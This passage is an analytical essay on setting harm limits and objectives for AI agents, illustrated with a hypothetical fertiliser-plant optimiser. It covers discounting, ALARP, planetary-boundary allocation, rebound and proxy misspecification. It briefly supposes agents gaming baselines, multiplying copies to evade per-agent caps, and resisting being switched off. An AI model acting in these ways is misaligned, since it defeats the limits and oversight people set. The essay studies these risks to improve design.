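A designer who copies a standard rate from finance therefore makes an ethical choice without noticing. In the two-state model of a system that never recovers, a change in the rate at around 2% switched the agent from protecting the system to risking it. The formula also assumes that growth continues. If the harm would leave future people poorer, g is negative and the rate can fall below zero, which would make future losses count for more than present ones.

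### When the worst case dominates the sum

Weitzman pursued this problem to an extreme in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009). He asked how much people should give up today to have one more unit of consumption for certain in the future. If consumption today is 1 and future consumption is C, the answer is

M = β × E[C^(−η)]

β is the discount for time, E means the expected value, and C^(−η) is how much an extra unit of consumption is worth to people who have C already. As C approaches zero, that worth grows without limit.

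Suppose η is 2, and each disaster in a series leaves people with a tenth of the consumption that the previous one would. An extra unit of consumption is worth 100 times as much after each disaster as after the one before. If each disaster is a thousand times less likely than the previous one, it adds a tenth as much to the expected value, and the total is finite. If each is half as likely, it adds 50 times as much, and the total has no limit.

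A distribution whose extreme outcomes stay this likely has a fat tail. Weitzman argued that climate change has one because people have little experience of a rapidly warming planet. Even if growth follows a thin-tailed bell curve, they have to estimate its width from limited data, and allowing for errors in that estimate makes the tail fat. By his "dismal theorem", M can then exceed any finite amount.

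The theorem holds only if people value extra consumption without limit as they approach having nothing, the tail is sufficiently fat, and consumption has no floor. Weitzman did consider a floor, which he tied to the value people place on survival, and showed that M rises without limit as the floor approaches zero. He concluded that a cost-benefit analysis of a possible catastrophe depends mostly on how the analyst treats the extreme cases, not that the world should spend everything on preventing climate change.

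In *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem* (2009), Nordhaus replied that the result holds only in the special case where very fat tails combine with very strong aversion to risk. People with such preferences would give up nearly everything to avoid a tiny chance of an asteroid strike, and real people don't behave that way. He also tried extreme settings in his own climate model and found that economic catastrophe required several of them at once, along with a failure to cut emissions as the evidence came in.

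Nordhaus seems right that the theorem can't supply a usable price, but Weitzman's more modest conclusion still holds. In the series of disasters above, moving the floor down by one step raises M about fiftyfold. An economist who saw that would probably distrust the number, but an optimiser would act on it and could put nearly all its effort into whichever disaster its designer happened to place last.

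### Bands of tolerable risk

Threshold rules avoid some of these problems by ruling out certain risks whatever the benefits. Britain's best-known set grew out of a public inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station. Sir Frank Layfield, who led the inquiry, recommended that HSE publish guidelines on tolerable risk, and said that public opinion should underlie the evaluation. HSE published its framework in 1988 and extended it to other industries. It divides risks into three bands. For an individual's chance of dying in a year, HSE gives these approximate boundaries:

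| Band | Workers | Members of the public |
|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable | Above 1 in 1,000 | Above 1 in 10,000 |
| Tolerable if as low as reasonably practicable | Between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in a million | Between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in a million |
| Broadly acceptable | Below 1 in a million | Below 1 in a million |

The limits protect individuals in a way that the value of a statistical life (VSL) doesn't. An agent that followed them couldn't choose the certain death of one person, however large the profit.

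HSE has a separate limit for large accidents. If a single industrial site could kill 50 or more people in one event, HSE regards a chance above 1 in 5,000 a year as intolerable. Fifty deaths at that probability come to 0.01 expected deaths a year. At the US price of $14.2 million per death, the risk would cost the operator $142,000 a year, so an agent constrained only by a price on harm would accept that risk at a profitable chemical works.

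HSE based that limit on one government's decision about one place. In the 1970s and 1980s, officials studied the industrial sites on Canvey Island in the Thames estuary, and after some improvements ministers judged the remaining risk just tolerable. HSE concedes that the limit may not suit very different risks, such as a burst dam.

### As low as reasonably practicable

In the middle band, an operator must stay under the limit and also make the risk "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). The legal test comes from *Edwards v National Coal Board*, a 1949 Court of Appeal case. As HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"* explains, an operator must adopt a safety measure unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it removes. Ordinary cost-benefit analysis would reject a measure that costs £2 million and prevents £1 million of harm, but ALARP may well require it. There is no formula for gross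 disproportion, but the larger the initial risk, the more the cost must outweigh the benefit before HSE accepts it as a reason to reject a measure. In most cases, inspectors compare what the operator does with established good practice.

This second requirement keeps risk down more than the upper limit does. In 1999/2000, the yearly risk of death in British construction was about 1 in 21,000, far below the limit, and HSE says that the limits "rarely bite". A maximiser bound only by the upper limit could let this risk rise about twentyfold before anything stopped it.

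A designer could approximate ALARP by combining a cap with a high penalty for each unit of harm. If the original fertiliser plant has a cap of 25 and a penalty of 2 per unit of harm, it makes 25 units of fertiliser and does 6.25 units of harm. The cap alone would allow four times as much harm. If the agent later finds a process that halves the harm, it makes 50 units and does 12.5 units of harm. The penalty still gives it a reason to limit the harm, and the cap applies if the process improves so much that the penalty alone would allow more than 25 units of harm.

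The hard part is choosing how much extra weight to give harm. British law lets inspectors and courts judge what counts as "grossly disproportionate", which works because an operator has to defend its decision to someone who can disagree. An agent that works out its own weighting faces no such test unless somebody checks it. HSE says the principles of the British framework haven't changed and that it still relies on them, although it is reviewing the ALARP guidelines it gives to inspectors (HSE, 2025).

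### When nature has no substitute

Conservation has a similar rule for irreversible losses. The economist Siegfried von Ciriacy-Wantrup proposed a "safe minimum standard" in 1952. Under Richard Bishop's 1978 version, people should keep enough of a species or habitat for it to survive, unless the cost is unacceptably large.

Suppose a developer could earn $10 million by building on the last marsh where a certain plant grows. The plant has an estimated 1% chance of yielding a medicine worth $500 million, so its expected value is $5 million. Cost-benefit analysis favours building, but the safe minimum standard would protect the marsh, because most countries can afford to give up $10 million and nobody can recreate the plant or be confident about the 1%. Like ALARP, the standard puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to do the damage.

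Somebody has to decide which harms are unacceptable. In 1978 the US Supreme Court stopped the nearly finished Tellico Dam in Tennessee to protect a small fish, the snail darter, under a law that left no room to weigh costs. Congress then changed the law to allow exemptions, and in 1979 it exempted the dam.

People disagree about how much harm to nature is tolerable partly because they disagree about whether produced wealth can replace it. Under weak sustainability, the present generation may use up natural wealth if it leaves enough machines, buildings and knowledge to make up for the loss. Under strong sustainability, it must preserve certain parts of nature whatever else it leaves. The dispute is partly about facts, such as whether a machine could do the job of the ozone layer, which none currently can. But even if engineers could replace everything useful that a forest does, some people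 would still consider its destruction a loss.

Weak sustainability gives an agent one total to increase, which includes a price for nature, while strong sustainability gives it several separate limits. Suppose a forest covers 100 hectares, each priced at $1 million, and the agent can create $1.2 million of equipment for every hectare it clears. Each hectare cleared raises total wealth, so the agent clears all 100. People would probably value the last hectare far more than the first, but a fixed price can't reflect that. A designer could make the price rise as the forest shrinks, or forbid the agent from clearing the last 30 hectares.

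### Fifty people or a billion dollars

Laws on frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models, now contain numerical thresholds for catastrophic harm, which a designer might be tempted to use as tolerances. *California SB 53* (2025) defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. Mayer Brown (2025) adds that the harm must arise from a single incident in which the model gives expert-level help with weapons of mass destruction, carries out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escapes the control of its developer or user.

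The thresholds changed during drafting. An analysis prepared for the California State Assembly describes an earlier version with a threshold of more than 100 people and the same $1 billion. New York's RAISE Act also changed. The bill the legislature passed in June 2025 defined "critical harm" as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage, and banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm. Amendments agreed when the governor signed it that December replaced most of the text with wording modelled on California's and removed the ban, so anyone who still cites the figure of 100 is probably relying on a superseded version.

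The California threshold resembles HSE's limit for large accidents, since both refer to about 50 people and a single event. But they do different jobs:

| | HSE's limit for large accidents | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Size of harm | 50 or more deaths | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage |
| Probability | More than 1 in 5,000 a year | Foreseeable and material, with no number |
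| Consequence | HSE regards the risk as intolerable | Developers must disclose how they handle the risk |

A risk that meets California's definition isn't automatically unlawful. According to an analysis for the California Legislature, the bill sets no particular standard but requires developers to explain "whether and how" they manage such risks. Large developers must also send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from their own use of the models, normally every three months. Developers must report critical incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if the danger is imminent. Large developers face penalties of up to $1 million per violation for breaking these rules or their own published plans, according to another analysis for the Legislature.

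The definition also doesn't make smaller harms acceptable. A model that contributed to 40 deaths would fall below the threshold, but ordinary law on negligence, crime and pollution would still apply. California's law concentrates on one group of dangers, which Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) contrasts with more immediate risks such as bias, misinformation and loss of privacy. The definition would probably also exclude an AI-run fertiliser plant slowly poisoning 1,000 people through their drinking water, because that wouldn't be a single incident. An agent that treated any harm below the threshold as acceptable could therefore do enormous damage in small or slow steps.

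The numbers are also provisional. From 2027, California's Department of Technology must review the definitions every year and recommend changes.

### Social harms without a common unit

Deaths and property damage are fairly easy to count. People also care about losing a home or a way of life, and about who imposes a risk on whom. HSE says there are no generally agreed weights for comparing, say, a child's death with an elderly person's, or an ordinary death with one from a disease people dread.

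HSE's decisions show how far public concern can diverge from the number of deaths. In 1993, four young people died on a canoeing trip in Lyme Bay. The risk of such activities had been low, but the government introduced the kind of licensing system it normally reserved for explosives factories and nuclear plants, and public consultation supported this. Gas appliances killed only about 1 in 1.5 million people a year in the late 1990s, which falls in the broadly acceptable band. HSE still made them a priority for enforcement, because some of the deaths happened when landlords avoided the cost of simple checks, leaving tenants to bear the risk.

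A designer could weight every social harm and add them up, but the agent will use those weights as exchange rates. Suppose an index adds 1 point for each family forced to move and subtracts 1 for every ten jobs created. An agent whose plan floods a valley with 100 families in it can cancel the resulting 100 points by creating 1,000 jobs in another city. The families never agreed to that exchange and the jobs go to strangers, though economists might defend the weight as an average of survey responses.

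Separate limits prevent that exchange, but the designer has to choose more of them. Some decisions may be better left to the people affected. The agent would report how many families each plan displaces, and the families or their representatives would decide.

### Eckersley's argument against one exact utility function

A utility function assigns a number to every possible outcome, so that a better outcome always has a higher number. If designers could agree on the right one, it would replace all the prices and limits above. Eckersley, in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, argues that designers shouldn't give a powerful AI any exact utility function. His argument runs roughly as follows:

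1. An exact utility function ranks every pair of outcomes, and its rankings never go round in a circle.
2. Some high-stakes decisions affect how many people will exist and how well they will live.
3. People have several strong moral convictions about such outcomes.
4. No ranking of the kind in step 1 can respect all of these convictions.
5. There is no consensus on which conviction to give up, so it would be irresponsible to build the rejection of one into a machine.
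6. High-stakes systems should therefore not rank outcomes by one exact utility function.

The fourth step rests on theorems in population ethics, the branch of philosophy that compares outcomes with different numbers of people. The philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius proved several. One of the simplest uses four conditions, which the following invented populations put into conflict:

| Population | Who lives in it |
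|---|---|
| W1 | A million people with very good lives, at a welfare level of 100 |
| W2 | The same million at 101, plus a vast number of others at 1 |
| W3 | As many people as in W2, all at 2 |
| W4 | As many people as in W3, all at 3 |

W2 is at least as good as W1 because it makes everyone in W1 better off and adds people whose lives are worth living. W3 is at least as good as W2 if the added group is large enough, because W3 shares welfare equally and nearly everyone gains. W4 is better than W3 because everyone in it has a better life. So W4 must be better than W1. But many people feel sure that a million excellent lives are at least as good as any number of lives barely worth living, which makes W1 at least as good as W4. These four judgements form a circle, so no utility function can satisfy all four.

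Eckersley argues that learning from human feedback doesn't avoid the problem, because the people giving the feedback hold the same conflicting convictions. If the system must turn their answers into a single ranking, it will violate one of those convictions.

He suggests two ways to make the objective uncertain. In the first, a partial ordering, the agent can judge two outcomes to be incomparable. It must do this for at least two of the four comparisons, because if only W1 and W4 are incomparable, the other three comparisons still imply that W4 is better. In the second, the agent gives a probability that one outcome is better than another. Any definite ranking breaks at least one of the four judgements, so if the agent spreads its belief over many rankings, the probabilities of breaking each judgement must add up to at least 1. At least one judgement therefore has at least a 25% chance of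 being wrong. For a circle of n + 1 judgements, that minimum is 1/(n + 1).

An agent with such probabilities could take the action most likely to be best if its probability was clearly higher than the next action's, and otherwise ask a person. Eckersley also conjectures that uncertain agents would be less dangerous. He expects that a powerful agent certain of an open-ended goal would disempower almost anyone who might interfere, while an uncertain one would do so only when others probably threaten a wide range of goals.

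Some philosophers reject the fifth step. Michael Huemer, for example, defends the conclusion that a large enough population with lives barely worth living is better than a small happy one. A designer who agreed with him could write an exact utility function without contradiction. Eckersley argues that too many people disagree about such views for anyone to impose one of them through a powerful system, which makes his argument partly political. He doesn't claim that the views are false.

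The theorem also covers less than the conclusion does. It concerns choices that change the size of the population, whereas the fertiliser agent mostly chooses between outcomes for the same people. It doesn't rule out a consistent ranking of river damage against food production, though any such ranking may be unfair. Eckersley replies that similar conflicts arise between other goals and cites impossibility results about fairness in risk scores. For instance, if two groups reoffend at different rates, an imperfect score generally can't be equally well calibrated for both and also have the same rates of false positives and false negatives for both. However, each such conflict has to be proved separately.

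An agent's uncertainty can also disappear when it acts. If it gives each possible utility function a probability and maximises the weighted average, that average is itself an exact utility function and must also conflict with one of the four judgements. If the agent instead compares outcomes two at a time, is 75% confident in each judgement, and always chooses the outcome more likely to be better, it will move from W1 to W2, W3, W4 and back to W1. Eckersley notes that such an agent may need to keep a record of its past choices.

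The drawback of a partial ordering is that it may not determine what the agent should do. Eckersley lists several responses, such as doing nothing, choosing at random or asking for supervision, and admits that none is ideal. Doing nothing can itself cause harm if the agent runs a hospital or a power grid.

His conjecture about safer behaviour is unproven, and its exception may be too broad. People who can switch an agent off threaten nearly every goal it might have, so even an agent that is quite unsure which goal it should pursue could have a reason to stop them.

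## From a planetary limit to a limit on one agent

The nitrogen boundary limits humanity as a whole to fixing 62 million tonnes a year. An agent running one fertiliser company can't work out from that figure whether to make a million tonnes or none, so somebody has to give it a share. If it checks only its own output, 3 million tonnes looks small beside 62 million. If it checks the world total of 165 million, humanity is over the boundary whatever the company does.

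Researchers call the work of setting and applying such shares absolute environmental sustainability assessment. The assessor checks whether the harm from a product, company or country fits within its share of what the planet can take, whereas an ordinary environmental comparison shows whether one product does less harm than another. The assessor divides the harm by the assigned share, and any result above 1 is a failure. Measuring the harm is mostly a scientific task, but the share depends on a view of what is fair.

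### Dividing 62 million tonnes

*Sharing the safe operating space* does this by dividing the global limit among individuals, then adding up their shares to find an industry's share. It tries dividing the limit equally per person, in proportion to current impact (called grandfathering), and by ability to pay. PBL, the Dutch government's environmental research agency, used three approaches with the same names to scale boundaries down to the EU, the US, China and India. Need is another possible basis for dividing a limit.

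To see how much these rules differ, suppose producer A makes all the fertiliser for a rich country and producer B does the same for a poor one. Each country has 83 million people, 1% of the world's 8.3 billion. A fixes 3.3 million tonnes of nitrogen a year, or 2% of the world total, and B fixes 825,000 tonnes, or 0.5%. The rich country has 3% of world income and the poor one has 0.3%. These figures leave out the nitrogen that crops such as soybeans fix.

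| Rule | A's share (million tonnes) | A's cut | B's share (million tonnes) | B's cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal per person | 0.62 | 81% | 0.62 | 25% |
| In proportion to past use | 1.24 | 62% | 0.31 | 62% |
| By need | 0.50 | 85% | 0.75 | 9% |
| Cuts in proportion to income | 0.21 | 94% | 0.52 | 37% |
| Shares in proportion to income | 1.86 | 44% | 0.19 | 77% |

The equal share comes to about 7.5 kg of nitrogen per person, compared with 20 kg now. In the third row, the poor country needs 9 kg per person because its soils are depleted, while the rich one needs 6 kg because decades of heavy fertilising have left nutrients in the ground. That rule works only if needs across the world average 7.5 kg or less per person, or about 62 million tonnes in total. If needs are higher, some people will get less than they need or the boundary will be exceeded.

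The last two rows could both be called "ability to pay". When countries divide the cuts in proportion to income, the rich country gives up the most. PBL seems to mean this when it writes of the ability to pay for reducing environmental pressure. *Sharing the safe operating space* describes its rule as proportional to economic activity. If that refers to the share itself, the rich country keeps the most. The two readings differ ninefold for producer A, so a designer who told an agent to use "ability to pay" would still have to specify which one.

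Each rule has merits. Equal shares treat everyone alike. Allocating by past use disrupts the fewest existing farms, but it gives the most to whoever has polluted the most. Lind and Andersen (2024), in *From Planetary Boundaries to Planetary Politics*, looked at ten studies that scale boundaries down to countries and identified two main difficulties, choosing the rule and turning a global indicator into one that a country can use. Dao and Friot (2025), in *Planetary Boundaries*, review the methods for setting national limits.

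Some conclusions may hold under several rules. In the table, both producers have to cut under every rule. PBL found that none of the four economies it studied was living within the global safe operating space, based on their 2010 footprints.

The second step, from people to industries, needs its own rule. *Sharing the safe operating space* uses people's spending as a guide to what they think important. This fails for nitrogen if applied mechanically. If households spend 15% of their budget on food, food would get only 15% of the nitrogen and the rest would go to other goods and services, such as phones and haircuts, even though the boundary covers only nitrogen fixed for farming. A designer would have to give the whole amount to food and then divide it among producers, perhaps by how much food each one's fertiliser grows.

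### When no room is left

A share of a boundary that humanity has already crossed is hard to use as an instruction. If every producer dropped to its share tomorrow, the world would lose 62% of its fixed nitrogen and harvests would fall sharply. The usual answer is a cap that shrinks each year. To go from 165 to 62 million tonnes in equal steps over 20 years, the world would have to cut nitrogen fixation by about 5 million tonnes each year.

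The yearly steps matter more for an optimiser than for a human manager. If the designer gave producer A only the final figure and the date, a maximiser would make 3.3 million tonnes a year for 19 years and then drop to its share. If every producer did this, about twice as much excess nitrogen would reach fields over the period as on the steady path.

The air already holds 76 parts per million more carbon dioxide than the planetary boundary allows, so there is no remaining room to share. The excess is roughly 590 billion tonnes, or 71 tonnes for each person alive. Under an equal split, each person would have to remove that amount, and somewhat more in practice, because the sea and the land would release some of the CO2 they have absorbed. No factory can meet such a limit by reducing its own emissions, so a usable instruction has to be based on a chosen path back to the boundary.

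Grandfathering gives a new plant nothing because the plant has no past use. It could buy a share from an existing producer, which keeps the total constant. Some campaigners want the total to fall. TABLE (2026), a platform for debate about food, summarised a set of demands that call on political leaders to "rein in, regulate and shrink" the nitrogen fertiliser industry. An agent whose objective is output would do worse on that objective with every step of that plan.

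### Shares that don't add up

The shares under any one rule add up to 62 million tonnes, but producers don't have to use the same rule. If producer A sets its share by income and producer B sets its share by need, together they claim 2.61 million tonnes, while no single rule in the table gives them more than 2.05 million. Each could publish an assessment showing that it keeps to a recognised fair share, and if other producers chose in the same way, the world would be well over the boundary.

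Agents can also overshoot when everyone agrees on the rule and does the division correctly. In the earlier example, ten plants share a river that can bear 25 units of harm, and the harm is the square of their combined output divided by 100. Each plant's equal share is 2.5 units of harm. An agent that applies the formula only to its own plant's output makes 15.8 units of fertiliser to stay within that share. Together the ten plants then make 158 units and cause 250 units of harm, ten times the tolerance. The mistake is to divide the harm instead of the output. Harm depends on the square of combined output, so the harms calculated separately for each plant don't add up to the total. The river can bear a total output of 50 units, so each plant can make 5.

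For the same reason, "the harm this agent caused" may have no single value. When the ten plants make 5 units each, closing any one of them reduces the harm from 25 to 20.25. By that measure each plant caused 4.75 units of harm, and the ten figures add up to 47.5, nearly twice the harm that occurred. A price based on the 4.75 figure could still be right, because it reflects the harm each agent's own decision adds. But a regulator could not check compliance by adding up the ten figures.

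A limit on each agent also gives operators a reason to run more agents. If the rule allows every agent 5 units, an operator can run two copies and reach a total of 10. The limit therefore has to apply to the river or the owner, and any new copy has to take its share from an existing one.

### Suppliers and baselines

Producer A can comply with a limit of 0.62 million tonnes on its own factories by buying the other 2.68 million tonnes of nitrogen as ammonia from a supplier abroad and finishing the fertiliser at home. It sells as much as before, so the fields receive the same amount.

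One remedy is to count the harm behind everything a company sells or a country consumes, wherever that harm happens. The New Zealand Ministry for the Environment's *A safe operating space for NZ Aotearoa* (2020) covers both this consumption view and the production view, which counts what happens inside the country. New Zealand exports much of its food, so the choice makes a large difference there. Either method works if everyone uses the same one. If the ammonia supplier counts its production and producer A counts its purchases, both count the same tonne. If each assigns it to the other, neither counts it, which is the result an agent that maximises output would prefer if it could choose.

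Many claims about reduced harm compare what happened with what would have happened otherwise. Suppose producer A's agent lowers output from 3.3 to 3.0 million tonnes. It has saved 0.3 million tonnes compared with last year, or 0.6 million compared with a forecast that output would rise to 3.6 million. But its output is still 2.4 million tonnes above an equal share per person. An agent rewarded for savings would gain most by arguing for the forecast as the baseline, and could gain even more by writing the forecast itself.

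An agent can game grandfathering in a similar way. If future shares depend on output in a base year, producing 100,000 extra tonnes in that year earns the agent about 38,000 tonnes of extra allowance every year afterwards. A designer can prevent this by choosing a base year that ended before the rule was announced.

Estimates of how much AI could help the climate depend on such comparisons. Falk and Gaffney (2026), in *What an Earth aligned economy now requires from AI Hyperscalers*, cite one forecast that AI could cut emissions by 3.2 to 5.4 billion tonnes a year by 2035 and another of about 1.4 billion. The two cover different sectors and assume different levels of adoption. Falk and Gaffney warn that no single company can claim part of these totals as emissions it has avoided. They also reject subtracting the emissions AI helps prevent from those it helps cause. This is a sensible rule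 for an agent too, because the figure for prevented emissions rests on a guess about what would otherwise have happened, while the emissions caused can be at least partly metered.

### When efficiency raises total use

Rebound is the extra use that follows when something becomes cheaper or more efficient. If the extra use exceeds the saving, total use rises. Economists call this the Jevons paradox. Stockholm Resilience Centre's *Aligning AI development with planetary and societal sustainability* gives the example of logistics software that lowers the emissions from each delivery but leads people to order more.

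The outcome depends on how strongly people respond to the lower cost. Suppose an agent doubles the amount of crop that farmers get from each tonne of nitrogen, and that nitrogen is the whole cost of the crop. If a 1% fall in cost raises demand by e%, total nitrogen use changes by a factor of

2^(e − 1)

With e = 0.5, nitrogen use falls by 29%. With e = 1, it doesn't change, and with e = 1.5, it rises by 41%. Nitrogen is only part of the real cost of a crop, so the rebound would be smaller than this.

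Pérez-Ortiz (2026), in *AI Must Become Planet-Centered, Not Just Human-Centered*, reports that automating a car lowers its operating emissions by 21% on average through better fuel economy. Automation also makes travel easier, and estimates of the extra distance households would drive range from 2% to 47%. With 2% more driving, operating emissions fall by 19%. With 47% more, they rise by 16%, and the two effects cancel at about 27% more driving. One study that also counted manufacturing, infrastructure and increased use found that self-driving electric cars may emit about 8% more over their lives than ordinary electric cars.

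So rebound can cancel a saving, but these figures don't show that it usually does. Operating emissions still fall across more than half of the estimated range. Rebound also benefits people, for example through more food or easier journeys, and a designer would have to weigh those benefits against the harm.

Rebound can raise total harm under an intensity limit or a fixed price, as the cleaner fertiliser process showed, but not under a cap on the total. The cap has to cover where the extra use happens, though. A cap on a carmaker's factory doesn't limit the harm from longer commutes, and a cap on the electricity an AI company uses doesn't limit the harm from the extra flights its travel-planning agent sells.

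### What recent proposals would limit

Several recent proposals would bring planetary limits into the design or governance of AI. Gaffney, Luers and colleagues (2025), in *The Earth alignment principle for artificial intelligence*, offer a general principle, Pérez-Ortiz sets out a way of designing and testing systems, and O'Neill and colleagues want to change the economy in which companies build AI. *Constraining the Technosphere* (2026), a preprint that has not been through peer review, would have models refuse certain requests. They limit different things:

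| Proposal | The AI industry's footprint | Uses of AI | An agent's own objective | Divides a global limit? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaffney and colleagues | Yes | Yes | Only indirectly | No |
| Pérez-Ortiz | Only as one of many wider effects | Yes | Yes, during design | No |
| O'Neill and colleagues | Yes, with caps and taxes | Yes | Yes | Caps the total and leaves the shares to politics |
| *Constraining the Technosphere* | Only indirectly | Yes | Yes, with refusal rules and rewards | Not by refusal alone |

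Earth alignment means developing and using AI in ways that promote planetary stability for the benefit of humankind. Gaffney and colleagues judge AI systems on a scale from strong alignment to strong misalignment. A strongly aligned system speeds up the move to sustainable production and consumption, or at least doesn't obstruct it. It also has to share access and power fairly and support social trust. Gaffney and colleagues ask governments to consider classifying systems that could foreseeably threaten the stability of the Earth system as high or unacceptable risk. They want companies to examine their business models as well as their data centres, because a service funded by advertising may profit from higher consumption.

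This leaves the fertiliser agent without an instruction. If producer A's agent makes 3.3 million tonnes, as the human managers did before it, it has obstructed something when judged against any share in the table, but not when judged against last year's output. Gaffney and colleagues could reply that a principle can guide decisions without containing the numbers. They cite the precedent of "common but differentiated responsibility", a phrase that has shaped climate negotiations for decades. That is a fair reply, but those negotiations have never produced an agreed formula for each country's share.

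Falk and Gaffney apply the principle to the largest cloud companies. The International Energy Agency expects data centres to use about 945 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2030, up from 415 in 2024. Falk and Gaffney accept that electricity use, and possibly emissions, may rise for a while, but they would require each company to say when its emissions will fall again and to publish near-term milestones. The limit is on absolute emissions, so a company can't meet it through efficiency alone. However, each company proposes how high its own emissions may peak, and nobody has to check that the combined peaks are consistent with a global emissions path. Falk and Gaffney disclose that several companies shaping the AI economy belong to their organisation or work with it.

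Pérez-Ortiz, who also co-wrote the Rudd-Jones paper on experiments with agents in a simulated climate and economy, is concerned with "wicked" problems, in which people disagree about the goal and every intervention changes the system. For these problems, Pérez-Ortiz proposes that developers map the system around an AI tool and write down how its outputs should lead to a good result. They would also test for rebound and compare the tool with using no AI. After release, they would watch for wider effects and have a plan for withdrawing the tool. A well-defined task, such as pointing the turbines in a wind farm, would need only standard practice.

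That process might well have caught the fertiliser plant's nitrous oxide before anyone built the treatment. But it doesn't determine who gets the nitrogen. She wants developers to show the trade-offs between goals instead of combining them in one score, and a chart of those trade-offs can show what producer B would lose if producer A got another tonne, but not which of them should get it.

She answers the objection that AI safety research already covers this by arguing that it mostly studies whether systems do what people intend, and a system that behaves as intended can still do damage when millions of people use it. Others object that planetary systems are outside an AI researcher's job. She replies that every design already contains assumptions about the surrounding system, and that stating them is better than hiding them. She also makes the falsifiable claim that narrowly optimised systems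 in wicked settings are more likely to worsen instability than to reduce it. To test this, researchers would need to settle in advance which systems count as planet-centred. Otherwise defenders could explain away any failure by saying that the developers hadn't mapped the system well enough.

O'Neill and colleagues come closest to an instruction. They would guide AI by the Doughnut, a diagram by the economist Kate Raworth. Its inner ring is a social foundation of minimum levels of things such as health, education and employment, and its outer ring is an ecological ceiling based on the planetary boundaries. The aim is for everyone to live between the two. O'Neill and colleagues describe a hypothetical future in which AI improves health and education and reduces nutrient pollution, but worsens employment, equality, water use and the climate. A single score might record that as progress. The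 Doughnut would still show each shortfall and overshoot, because meeting one threshold doesn't make up for missing another.

The satisficing they recommend would mean meeting all of these thresholds, and their resource caps would prevent rebound. For the AI industry, the caps could limit data-centre energy or set "compute budgets", which restrict how much computing people may use.

A compute budget limits the industry's own footprint but only loosely limits the effects of AI. O'Neill and colleagues estimate from five models released between 2022 and 2024 that the model size needed to pass a certain test halved about every three months. At that pace, the same budget could run roughly twelve times as many equally able agents after a year. An agent managing a fertiliser company might also need very little computing to do great damage. O'Neill and colleagues could reply that their caps also apply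 to energy and materials across the whole economy, so a cap on nitrogen would bind the company whether a person or an AI ran it.

That reply addresses the problem of rebound but not that of allocation. Producer A can't work out how much to make from the world's total shortfalls and overshoots, and an agent told to get humanity into the Doughnut can't do so alone. O'Neill and colleagues would leave allocation to citizens' assemblies, direct democracy and institutions at several levels. They also favour AI tools that help people decide, rather than agents that decide for them, so they might object to putting an agent in charge of the plant at all. Their approach is slow and politically demanding, and most of it requires changes that no AI designer can make, but it leaves the decision about shares to people who have some claim to make it.

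*Constraining the Technosphere* holds that current training methods aim models at human preferences and treat the biosphere as a side issue. Its proposed design, Biosphere Sentinel, would turn ecological limits into hard rules that make a model refuse certain requests during use, and would reinforce those rules with rewards during training. The preprint argues that voluntary restraint is unstable when companies compete, which is a good reason to want firm rules. The same argument suggests that the rules would have to apply to every company's models, because users would otherwise take refused requests to a competitor.

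A model also has to apply a refusal rule to one request at a time. Humanity has crossed the nitrogen boundary, so a rule against adding to any crossed boundary would forbid a model to help with ordinary farming. If the rule exempts small amounts, a thousand users can each ask for help with a small expansion, and the model will approve them all even if the total is large. It would be easier to have the model refuse any plan that exceeds the plant's legal permit, but a government would first have to decide how much nitrogen the permit should allow.

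## What happens to harms the objective leaves out

A permit that limits how much nitrogen a plant may release doesn't cover the plant's effects on the climate, the air its neighbours breathe or the people it employs. No permit or objective will list every such effect that people care about. Two theoretical papers examine how much damage an omission can do when the agent is a strong optimiser.

### Several values and one budget

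*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a world in which people value L different things, such as crops, clean water and free time. Each thing has a level, where higher is better, and a floor, which is the lowest level it can reach. Resources are limited, so once the world is using them fully, more of one thing means less of another.

People's true utility rises with each of the L things, but the designer gives the agent a proxy that includes only some of them. The agent keeps moving the world towards states with a higher proxy score.

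If the agent eventually settles on a state, everything the proxy doesn't name will be at its floor. To see why, suppose the proxy names output but not clean water, and clean water is still above its floor. The agent could score higher by giving up a little clean water and using the freed resources to make a little more output, so it hasn't settled yet.

Whether this is a disaster depends on how bad the floor is. The main theorem says that optimising any incomplete proxy eventually pushes true utility below any level u you care to name, under two conditions:

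- If the world moves far enough in any direction, it becomes either impossible or worse than u. (Formally, for every u, the possible states with a utility of at least u form a compact set, which means closed and bounded.)
- At least one unnamed thing has a low enough floor. The lower u is, the lower the floor has to be.

The result holds however the agent searches, and for any proxy that rises continuously with the things it measures. The first condition is also necessary. Without it, true utility would keep returning to an acceptable level for at least one combination of an incomplete proxy and a route to a high score.

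### Trading clean water for output

A small invented example meets the first condition. Let o be output and w be clean water, with o + w = 10, and let true utility be

U = −e^(−o) − e^(−w)

Utility is always negative here, and values closer to zero are better. The scales work like a thermometer, so a level of zero doesn't mean that none of the measured quantity is present, and a negative w means the water is badly polluted.

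| Output | Clean water | True utility |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | −0.14 |
| 5 | 5 | −0.01 |
| 8 | 2 | −0.14 |
| 10 | 0 | −1 |
| 15 | −5 | −148 |
| 20 | −10 | −22,026 |

Suppose an agent that maximises output starts in the first row. Its first three units do people a lot of good, because output is scarce and water is plentiful. Anyone who tested the agent only that far would conclude that the objective works. The proxy score keeps rising throughout, but after (5, 5) each further unit of output is worth less than the water it uses up, and each lost unit of water does about 2.7 times as much harm as the one before.

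Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show the same pattern in a model of a content recommendation system. People value advertising revenue, engagement quality, diversity and community well-being equally, and the squares of the four levels can add up to at most 100. The proxy includes only revenue and engagement. If those two start at 1 and the other two at 7, total utility is 16. As the system optimises the proxy, utility rises to 20 when all four levels reach 5, then falls to about 14 as diversity and well-being approach zero.

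That final loss is small because nothing in this version can fall below zero. A floor of w = 0 in the water example would likewise limit the damage to −1. The agent would still drive the water to that floor, but the theorem would no longer guarantee an arbitrarily large loss, because its first condition requires a true utility with no lower limit. Some people would deny that any harm to a river is bad without limit.

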